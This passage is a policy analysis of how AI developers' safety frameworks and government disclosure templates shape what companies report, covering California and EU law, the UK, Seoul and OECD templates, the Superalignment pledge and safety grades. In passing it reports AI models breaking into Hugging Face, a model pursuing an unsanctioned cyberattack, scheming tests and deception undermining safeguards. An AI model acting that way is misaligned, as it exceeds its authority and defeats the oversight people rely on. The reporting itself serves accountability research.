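The legal deadlines also cover less than they seem to. California counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A hack that injures nobody might not be reportable in California, though the EU code's five-day limit for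 serious cybersecurity breaches could cover it.

The public sees little of what companies do report, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

### Are companies restating the law?

Some passages follow the legal texts almost word for word.

| Subject | Legal text | Company's text | What the company added |
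|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | California: "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" | OpenAI: "development, storage, use, or deployment of our most advanced frontier models" | Nothing |
| Crimes by AI | California: "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" | OpenAI: "a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" | Three tiers for loss of control |
| Governance | California: "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" | OpenAI: "ensure implementation of the processes in this Framework" | The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes |
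| Governance | The same | Google: "ensure the robust implementation of the processes outlined" | Nothing about who decides |
| Early review of the framework | EU code: if a company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its framework is "materially undermined" | Google: uses both phrases | Nothing |

Copied wording can be useful. If two companies define a risk in the same words, readers can compare what they do about it, whereas a company writing its own definition could word it to escape its duties. OpenAI promises to publish and justify material changes to its framework within 30 days. That repeats California's rule, but it is easier to check than the Seoul promise to publish changes, which had no deadline.

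Companies may have copied from an intermediary, too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers developers ready-made text, with a key showing which parts come from which law. Its definition of cyber risk is nearly identical to OpenAI's, probably because both definitions come from the EU code. METR warns that the draft isn't what it would recommend if there were no regulation.

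Legal wording can also lose detail when companies reuse it. In its June 2026 proposals for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with the one in California's act. But its definition refers to "significant death, injury, or damage", while the act gives figures.

### Google's single framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't name either law, but several of its additions fit them well. Google didn't write a separate compliance document.

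The best example is security. Under the EU code, a company has to protect its models at least against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Google's new "Security Level 2+" targets exactly these two groups, with example measures such as dedicated insider risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The previous version recommended a general industry level without these additions. Google says only that the new level "may include" these measures, but an employee or auditor could still check for them. The law probably added detail here, although Google could have had its own reasons to worry about insiders.

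Google's disclosures on governance, by contrast, became less specific. Google had already stopped naming its internal councils in September 2025. Both laws require companies to address governance, and version 3.1 adds a three-sentence section on it. There, Google states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but doesn't explain how. The statement closely matches the code's requirement, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), that companies "clearly define, assign and document" responsibilities "across all organizational levels".

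*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls this section thin because it doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer still considers the new version a meaningful improvement, partly because Google added thresholds for "significant" harm below those for "severe" harm. For weapons, however, the two thresholds differ only in those words, and Google explains neither. An obvious option was to use California's figures of 50 people or $1 billion.

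Nor did Google restore the number it had removed from its threshold for faster AI research. Version 3.1 still compares progress with "historical rates".

### A reason to promise less

California can now fine a company that breaks its own framework. This makes a precise promise riskier than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, which is very hard to break. The state's law lists the topics a framework must cover, but on most of them it only requires a company to describe "how" it approaches the subject, so a cautious lawyer would advise writing as little as that allows.

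The timing is weak evidence that legal caution led xAI and Google to make their frameworks less specific. The EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. xAI published a framework without its earlier capability thresholds on 20 August, and Google published its vaguer version on 22 September, a week before California's act became law. However, neither company is known to have given legal caution as its reason, and both were under competitive pressure, which could also explain the changes.

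Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two safety documents, which lets them promise more in the one that the law doesn't directly enforce. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plans for complying with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

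In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the act for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but it announced the change and gave its reasons. The promise was in the voluntary policy, so the act's requirement to follow a published framework probably didn't apply to it. The act also forbids materially false statements, in any document, about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but a company can withdraw a promise without making a false statement.

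Meta's April 2026 framework is also mixed. It added loss of control, a risk both laws name, but doesn't disclose its thresholds. California's wording may allow this, since a company can describe its approach to thresholds without publishing them.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI says only that it "may" notify law enforcement. California law now requires the company to tell the authorities within 24 hours about an incident that puts someone in imminent danger, whatever its framework says.

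The Future of Life Institute concluded in mid-2026 that companies were publishing and updating frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". This is a review panel's judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of the law from other changes that year.

### Enforcement so far

A legal template should produce better answers if companies expect someone to check those answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check them and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but according to METR the auditors will check whether a company followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe.

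The EU has more power and has begun to use it. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026 and has an evaluation unit of 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August it sent companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests are in effect another template, but officials can follow up on vague answers, which the UK and the OECD never had the power to do.

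On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. The statement was a warning, so it can't show whether enforcement makes companies write more specific disclosures. The frameworks that OpenAI and Google revise after answering the AI Office's questions will be better evidence.

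### When the template is secret

The US federal government has gone in the opposite direction. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to advanced models before release. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Under the EU code, outsiders know what companies are asked, even when they can't see the full answers. Under the American framework, they don't know what officials ask for, so they can't tell whether a company ignored a subject or was never asked about it, or which statements it volunteered. OpenAI's governance framework lists the US government among the bodies whose feedback may inform its risk assessments, but it doesn't say what that feedback was about.

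Outsiders can still compare what a company publishes before and after it takes part. If several companies start reporting the same new test at about the same time, they may be responding to a shared request, but they may also have copied each other or be reacting to the same incident.

Officials have good reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold the list of subjects. The government could publish its headings and the names of participating companies without revealing anything about a particular model.

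## Does the same company say different things under different templates?

The subjects OpenAI and Microsoft covered changed with the template, but mainly on training data and social benefits. Both companies described their training data to the UK government in 2023, left it out of the documents they published for the Seoul commitments in February 2025, and described it again two months later when the OECD asked. Both also told the OECD their conditions for stopping, although it had no question on the subject.

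From one template to the next, companies changed which subjects they covered more than they changed their wording. They reused several passages almost word for word, and a few of these no longer fit the question above them.

### The six documents

| | UK request | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer under the UK's headings, October 2023 | Progress update, February 2025 | Report, 15 April 2025 |
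| Microsoft | Answer under the UK's headings, October 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Report, 15 April 2025 |

The two February documents are the hardest to compare. OpenAI already had a safety framework, so it wrote a short update on its progress since the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Microsoft didn't have one, so it published the framework itself, which covers only severe risks. (OpenAI later gave the same name, Frontier Governance Framework, to the document it wrote for legal requirements.)

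The companies aren't independent cases either. In 2023 Microsoft was deploying OpenAI's models, and according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies' answers "should be read together".

### Five subjects compared

Each cell below shows whether the requester asked about a subject, whether the company covered it, and how specific the company was. "High" means the company gave a detail an outsider could look up or test, such as a number, a threshold, a named team or an outside tester. "Medium" means it described a definite practice without that kind of detail, and "low" means it made only a general statement. "In passing" means the company mentioned a relevant project or practice while writing about something else.

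**OpenAI**

| Subject | UK answer, 2023 | Update, February 2025 | Hiroshima report, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Asked; answered; high | Asked; answered; medium | Asked; answered; high |
| Training data | Asked; answered; high | Not asked; absent | Asked; answered; medium |
| Conditions for stopping | Asked; answered; low | Asked; answered; high | Not asked; answered; medium |
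| Loss of human control | Not asked by name; answered; high | Not asked by name; in passing; low | Not asked; answered; high |
| Social benefits | Not asked; absent | Asked; answered; high | Asked; answered; high |

**Microsoft**

| Subject | UK answer, 2023 | Framework, February 2025 | Hiroshima report, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Asked; answered; medium | Asked; answered; high | Asked; answered; high |
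| Training data | Asked; answered; medium | Not asked; absent | Asked; answered; medium |
| Conditions for stopping | Asked; mostly referred to OpenAI; low | Asked; answered; high | Not asked; answered; medium |
| Loss of human control | Not asked by name; in passing; low | Not asked by name; partly answered; high | Not asked; partly answered; low |
| Social benefits | Not asked; in passing; low | Not asked; in passing; low | Asked; answered; high |

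The requester asked about the subject in 17 of the 30 cells, and the company wrote at least something in all of them. In the 13 cells where the requester didn't ask, whether the company wrote anything depended on the subject. Eight of these cells covered stopping or loss of control, and the companies wrote something in every one. The other five covered training data and social benefits, and the companies wrote nothing in three and mentioned the subject only in passing in two.

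Some of this depends on judgement. OpenAI's February update covers Bletchley as well as Seoul, so the UK's heading on training data arguably still applied. If so, that cell should show that OpenAI ignored the question, since its closest reference is the phrase "data redaction" in a list of safeguards. Microsoft tracks "advanced autonomy", which counts here as partly about loss of control, though a stricter reader might treat it as a different subject.

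The specificity ratings are the least reliable part of this comparison. In Wang and colleagues' study, researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the scores even with yes-or-no indicators, and the ratings here come from a single reading on a looser scale. The missing subjects and repeated passages are easier to check. But both companies are large and American and helped draft the White House commitments, so they can't represent the industry, and a third company could easily break the pattern.

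### Old text under new headings

Microsoft reused the most text. In 2023 it wrote that model weights were "encrypted-at-rest and encrypted-in-transit where applicable". It repeated the sentence for the OECD in 2025 with two changes. It dropped "where applicable", which made the claim firmer, and expanded "model weights" to "Model weights, and other relevant elements", taking the last three words from the OECD's question. The sentences on data centre perimeters and time-limited staff access are the same in both documents.

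Two months earlier, Microsoft had published more specific security measures in its Seoul framework. Only core research, safety and security teams should have access to the weights of its most capable models, and security gets stricter as a model's risk level rises. For a model at the critical level, Microsoft expected to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. The Hiroshima answer on security has only the 2023 line that stricter controls apply "based on risk". Microsoft didn't reuse the more specific text there, perhaps because different staff wrote the two documents.

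Microsoft gave the UK and the OECD much of the same text on training data in response to different questions. Under the UK's heading on data input controls, it committed to "responsible data policies and practices for inputs and outputs of AI models". When the OECD asked how the company reduces harmful bias, Microsoft repeated that sentence and most of the paragraph that followed. The answer hardly addresses bias, and the closest it comes is saying that product teams may have to assess how inclusive and representative their datasets are.

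Microsoft's Hiroshima report also refers to a "Section 5D", but section 5 of the OECD's form has only two questions. Elsewhere it mentions a "Measurement section earlier in this report" that doesn't exist. Microsoft planned to publish its annual transparency report the following month, so it probably took much of the text from a draft of that report. This could also explain the Hiroshima report's length, which Bogen and colleagues list as 60 pages, compared with 30 for OpenAI's.

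OpenAI told the UK government that it removed "hate speech, adult content, sites that primarily aggregate personal information, and spam" from its training data. Eighteen months later, OpenAI gave the OECD the same list, in the same order, in its answer on privacy. Nobody had specifically asked OpenAI to cover the subject in its February update, which doesn't include the list.

OpenAI's answer to the OECD on model weights took its wording from an older template, the White House commitments of July 2023. OpenAI said that it treats unreleased weights "as core intellectual property", gives access only to people whose roles require it, and has an insider threat detection programme. The commitments contain all three points, two of them in nearly the same words. OpenAI had used less of this language in its answer to the UK, although it had signed the commitments only three months earlier. This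 is probably because the OECD's questions about weights closely follow the White House text, while the UK's heading was more open.

### What direct questions added

When the OECD asked whether companies have an insider threat detection programme, Microsoft named its Digital Security and Resilience Insider Threat Team, and OpenAI wrote that it has "a dedicated insider threat team". In 2023 the two companies had referred only to insider threat "monitoring" and "safeguards", and neither mentioned a team in February 2025. This is the clearest example in the six documents of a narrow question getting a more specific answer, though the teams may well have existed before the OECD asked.

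The OECD also asked how often companies review their security. Microsoft answered that it reviews its standards "at least annually". OpenAI wrote that it reviews controls continuously and has an independent audit at least once a year. Neither had given the UK government a response time when asked for one. Publicly committing to a yearly review is much safer than committing to a response time, because a company can't plan when someone will find a flaw.

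The answers about copyright also included new material. OpenAI wrote that it filters out websites it has identified as hosting pirated content, and removes duplicates from its training data. Microsoft argued that there is "no basis in copyright law" for a rightsholder to stop AI training on publicly available work. It had not made that argument to the UK government, although the UK's question also mentioned copyright. Legal disputes over training data had grown in the meantime, which may explain the new material better than the wording of the question does.

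A direct question could also produce less. Under the UK's broad heading on training data, OpenAI listed three sources:

- publicly available information on the internet
- information it licenses from third parties
- information from its users and human trainers

The OECD asked whether companies "provide information about the sources of data" used for training. OpenAI replied that its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks, provide this information at a high level because of trade secrets. It didn't name any sources in that answer. Microsoft pointed to its model cards and technical reports. Both companies answered the question as worded, because the OECD asked only whether they provide the information.

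OpenAI lists its data sources even when no government asks. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an outside assessment of what the company discloses, quotes almost the same three sources from the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The report still gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires data. By that standard, even the company's 2023 answer was not very informative, although it was fuller than the one it gave the OECD.

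### Stopping and losing control

OpenAI had no finished policy to give the UK government in 2023, and promised only that its Preparedness Framework would "provide for a spectrum of actions" against catastrophic outcomes. By February 2025, it could state the framework's maximum risk levels, "medium" for deployment and "high" for further development.

In its Hiroshima report two months later, OpenAI wrote that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and that a model with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. The new rule is harder to check because OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, although it also assigned the old scores itself.

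The OECD's form is unlikely to have caused the change. OpenAI had announced in February that it was revising its framework, including the thresholds, and published the revision in April. The form is also unlikely to explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of the dangerous capabilities it described to the OECD. OpenAI had listed persuasion as a tracked risk in both earlier documents, but had just removed it from the framework.

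Microsoft's record fits a template effect better. In 2023 it gave the UK government no condition under which it would stop, and instead supported a global licensing regime for frontier models. In its Seoul framework, it promised to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. It repeated that promise to the OECD, changing little more than "this framework" to the framework's name. So the Seoul governments' request led Microsoft to write a sentence that it then volunteered to the OECD. Neither 2025 document includes the licensing proposal.

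Microsoft says the framework "has its genesis" in Seoul. But its Hiroshima report also lists the framework among new policies that were part of its preparation for regulation, including the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's business may also have mattered, because a company that trains frontier models has more need of its own rule for stopping than one that mostly deploys someone else's.

OpenAI was most specific about loss of control when no heading named the subject. In 2023 it described outside tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and wrote about controlling AI systems "much smarter than us". In February 2025 it only listed "autonomy" among its risks and mentioned research into systems that follow human intent.

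OpenAI's Hiroshima report mostly uses the word "control" in a more ordinary sense. It describes "system oversight and control" as risks from too little human involvement or unclear procedures for raising problems. The report also cites outside tests of OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, but it mentions them in its discussion of testing, not in its list of risks.

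Both the UK and the OECD asked about safety research. In its 2023 answer to the UK, OpenAI described its Superalignment team and a commitment of 20% of its computing power. In its 2025 answer to the OECD, it described work on red teaming, interpretability, bias and misuse, but gave no figure for computing power and didn't mention superintelligence. The questions were similar enough that the loss of the Superalignment team explains the difference better than the template does. When the OECD asked a second question about safety research, OpenAI referred readers to its answer about labelling AI-generated content, probably by mistake.

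In 2023, Microsoft wrote nothing directly about losing control of a model. Its Seoul framework sets specific risk levels for autonomy. A medium-risk model can do software tasks that take a person a few hours, a high-risk one can do several days' worth of general work, and a critical one can fully automate AI research. Microsoft repeated the definition of autonomy to the OECD but left out the levels. The framework is mainly about capabilities that people could misuse and has little on a model resisting its developers. OpenAI defined loss of control only in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements, calling it an inability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model".

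### Was it the template or the passage of time?

A company may have written about a subject elsewhere before adding it to its answers. The table compares some of the later additions with earlier publications.

| Addition | Who asked | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on deployment and development, February 2025 | Seoul governments | Its December 2023 framework, five months before Seoul |
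| OpenAI's public benefit projects, February 2025 | Seoul governments, in their opening list | Separate announcements in 2024, including a clean energy hackathon |
| OpenAI's tests for scheming, April 2025 | Nobody | The o1 system card, December 2024 |
| OpenAI's copyright safeguards, April 2025 | OECD | Partly in the GPT-4o system card, August 2024 |
| Microsoft's promise to pause, February 2025 | Seoul governments | Absent from its 2023 answer |
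| Microsoft's work on the UN development goals, April 2025 | OECD | A September 2023 report |
| Both companies' insider threat teams, April 2025 | OECD | Insider threat measures in 2023, but no mention of a team |

The development goals are the clearest example. Microsoft published a report on them in September 2023, one month before it answered the UK. The UK's template had no heading on social benefits, and Microsoft didn't mention the goals. When the OECD asked about them in 2025, Microsoft cited the 2023 report. Since the report was available both times, the different questions explain the difference in Microsoft's answers much better than the passage of time does.

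OpenAI also wrote more about social benefits as the questions expanded. Its 2023 answer had no material on them. Its February 2025 document had a section that included work with Los Alamos National Laboratory and a phone number for reaching ChatGPT. Its OECD answer described a farming assistant in 12 Indian states and an accelerator for eight non-profits, and said that OpenAI's charter "aligns closely" with the UN goals. Some of the projects were new, but neither earlier document made the link to the goals.

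Microsoft's pause promise is less certain. A company may describe a practice on its website long before reporting it on a government form, and the lack of a promise in one 2023 answer doesn't prove that Microsoft had no such policy internally. Still, the UK government had asked directly, so Microsoft had a good reason to disclose any such policy.

In version 2.0 of its form, the OECD now asks how companies define thresholds for severe risks and cites the Seoul commitments as an example. It also includes a box for companies that avoid training data from large-scale piracy sites, a practice OpenAI had described a year earlier. Companies' answers may therefore have shaped the new questions. Microsoft says it contributed to the task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

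OpenAI and Microsoft both published second Hiroshima reports on 2 October 2026, and the OECD still lists their 2025 reports, so readers can compare each company's answers before and after a question changed. The comparison will be a poor test of how the template affects what companies say about thresholds, because both companies volunteered theirs before the OECD asked.

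## Which safety subjects are missing, and is the template the reason?

Some safety subjects are missing from companies' answers because no government asked about them. The most important gap is the lack of plans for controlling AI systems smarter than people, and it probably exists because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing plan. None of the four main templates included a question about this, but the Future of Life Institute looked for such plans at nine leading developers in 2026, partly by sending them a survey, and found no explicit public plan at any of them.

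Companies also left gaps where governments did ask, and a missing heading can't explain those. Most companies gave the UK no response times in 2023, and as of December 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signers still hadn't published the framework they had promised.

### Soares's list of missing requests

Nate Soares, one of the two critics who ranked the companies' answers to the UK, also listed what he thought governments had overlooked. In MIRI's version of the critique, he called written safety policies useful but much less important than five other steps.

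| What Soares wanted | Who would have to act | What later templates asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power and on AI capabilities | Governments | Thresholds that companies choose themselves (Seoul) |
| Central control and monitoring of chips | Governments | Nothing |
| An indefinite halt to the development of better chips | Governments | Nothing |
| Independent assessments of the risk from each company | Governments and companies | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" (Seoul) or "where appropriate" (Paris Call); yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
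| A plan for when the risks can't be fixed | Governments and companies | Conditions for stopping (Seoul); shutdown mechanisms (Paris Call) |

The first three are jobs for governments. A company can't monitor the world's chips by answering a template, so this omission isn't a fault in the company templates. The EU and California use amounts of computing power in their laws, but only to decide which companies the laws cover. Governments took on a small part of the first item in May 2024, when, according to the UK government, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. The Paris Call still had no thresholds two and a half years later.

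Soares wanted an independent panel of actuaries, the people who calculate risks for insurers, to estimate how dangerous each company's work is, separately from its benefits, so that nobody had to rely on the company's own estimate. Later templates asked for much less. In the text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies agree to consider outside evaluators' results but still make the assessment themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that some developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, pay the outsiders who test their models.

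Anthropic's own policy is the closest match to Soares's idea. As of April 2026, it required at least one outside reviewer whenever a risk report covered the company's most capable models and had significant redactions. The reviewer sees almost everything, judges the analysis and records any disagreements. But the review covers only one company's report, the company brings in the reviewer, and reports with few redactions don't need a review.

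Soares's last item was about what happens if a careful company announces that it can't proceed safely while smaller research groups are close behind. The Seoul text covers only the careful company, which has to stop. Anthropic later gave much the same problem as its reason for dropping its promise to pause alone.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The institute points out that both would do so only if companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company defined what would trigger or end a pause. Anthropic paused general release on its own in November, but it didn't pause training. None of the main templates has asked companies what they would do if they stopped and their rivals didn't.

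### Research on controlling smarter systems

The UK government's 2023 heading was about research on "risks posed by AI". Its more detailed paper listed ten research topics, including "reliability and controllability (or 'alignment')". The government gave examples such as offensive replies and failing to refuse harmful requests, but didn't mention systems smarter than the people supervising them.

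Soares disliked the phrase "address the emerging risks" because it suggested to him that companies would watch for bad behaviour and fix it before moving on. He expected that the whole current approach to AI might have to be abandoned, and he would have preferred a request for "technical AI alignment research".

OpenAI wrote about aligning superintelligence, though the template didn't require it. It said its current methods depend on people supervising AI and "will not work for superintelligence". It repeated its promise of 20% of its computing power for the Superalignment team, which was to solve the problem within four years by building an automated researcher of nearly human ability. Gray thought the four-year plan was "wildly unrealistic" but praised OpenAI for making a prediction that could be proved wrong. OpenAI's answer fit the template's heading, but other companies wrote about fairness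 or psychology under the same heading.

#### What happened to the pledge

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months and, according to Kahn's sources, never got close to 20%. Its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. The team published experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

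The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder.

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI, and their first question was whether it would honour the 20% commitment. OpenAI replied that it would, NDTV reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "as we said last july" the company would allocate at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", but OpenAI had told the UK government that the 20% was for Superalignment. A company-wide total is much easier to reach, since it could include the testing that OpenAI does before any release. The UK's template didn't cause the original promise, but it created a second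 public record of the promise, which shows that Altman's version was different.

The pledge shows that a company can make a very specific promise without a government asking for one. One weakness of such promises is that no requester has a reason to follow them up. The Seoul governments asked for research on "societal risks", and the OECD asked about safety research but not how much computing power it received. Journalists and senators checked on the pledge instead. Companies don't necessarily keep requested promises either. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was close to what the Seoul governments had asked for.

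OpenAI still supports work on the subject, though it closed the team. In February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the aims of preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try to do them. So the UK government now funds research on a subject that it barely mentioned in its 2023 request.

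### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute uses "existential safety" to mean how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Existential safety was the industry's weakest area in the Summer 2026 index.

| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Strategy for controlling such systems | Relevant research publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
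|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | No explicit strategy | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | No explicit strategy | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | No explicit strategy | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | F | None, but has started to engage with the subject | 9 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | None public; says it has an internal one | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | None public | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | F | None public | 0 |

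Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, along with survey answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

Ideally, the institute wants to see research plans that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon, a standard no company could honestly claim to meet. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team published a detailed technical report with two lines of defence against a model that pursues the wrong goals: changing the model itself and putting security measures around it. The institute treated this as a research agenda, not a strategy, but a more lenient reader might give Google DeepMind more credit.

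In April 2026, Meta added loss of control to its framework. The same revision replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and "Stop" with "Develop with mitigations" for critical ones, so the framework now has no firm promise to halt.

#### Objections to the index

The index has another problem besides the institute's history of campaigning, which Axios raised. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety practice. But this indicator counts toward the information-sharing grade, so it doesn't explain the low marks for existential safety.

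Mistral told Axios that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what counts as safe for everybody. Its concern about concentrated power is fair, but it doesn't offer a plan for controlling AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that xAI responded to the previous edition with an apparently automated message, "Legacy media lies".

A more serious limitation is that the institute, by its own admission, can't easily tell "poor transparency and poor strategy" apart. An F could mean that a company has no plan or that it hasn't published one.

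### Why are the subjects missing?

#### Nobody asked

The best evidence for this explanation is that companies have covered subjects when a requester added them. OpenAI addressed the subject of manipulation again when the EU asked about it, and Microsoft mentioned the UN development goals when the OECD asked about them. The Future of Life Institute says that "leading governance frameworks" don't explicitly address existential safety strategy either.

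But the institute's survey was also a kind of template, and Z.ai's answer about its internal strategy shows that the survey covered the subject. None of the five companies that replied supplied a public strategy. Companies may take a campaign group's survey less seriously than a government's request, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that adding a heading to the template wouldn't be enough to get them to publish a strategy.

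Governments may soon ask for more. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need to adopt. Later that month, it examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned cyberattack.

#### Companies had nothing to report

Scientific uncertainty seems the best explanation for the lack of plans to control smarter systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by researchers at universities and AI safety organisations, describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus". Z.ai told the institute that there were "still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer them in favour of more practical goals. Anthropic expects AI systems to do much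 of the research behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that their capacity for deception could undermine its safeguards.

Companies could still publish what they would do if no solution arrived in time, because managers can decide that without a scientific breakthrough.

In other cases a company has nothing to report because it hasn't done the work. Human uplift trials, for example, measure how much a model helps people cause harm. The institute found that no company had run them on the flagship models it assessed. Researchers already know how to run these trials, so scientific uncertainty is a weak reason for skipping them.

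#### Companies had reasons not to say

Secrecy is most justified for security, because publishing details would help thieves. Low public scores on security are also weak evidence of how good a company's protection is. The Future of Life Institute didn't try to grade security because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

At Seoul, the UK and Republic of Korea governments allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments. A company that leaves a subject blank in a public document could therefore have answered in full privately, but it can't cite security as a reason to tell nobody.

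Security is a much weaker reason for keeping other subjects secret. Publishing the conditions for a pause wouldn't help anyone steal a model, though companies may prefer not to be held to them.

Companies can also hide bad news. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause and OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company later told the senators that it wouldn't enforce such agreements in most cases. When the OECD asked about its safety research in 2025, OpenAI had an obvious place to report what had happened to the 20%, but its answer gave no figure for computing power.
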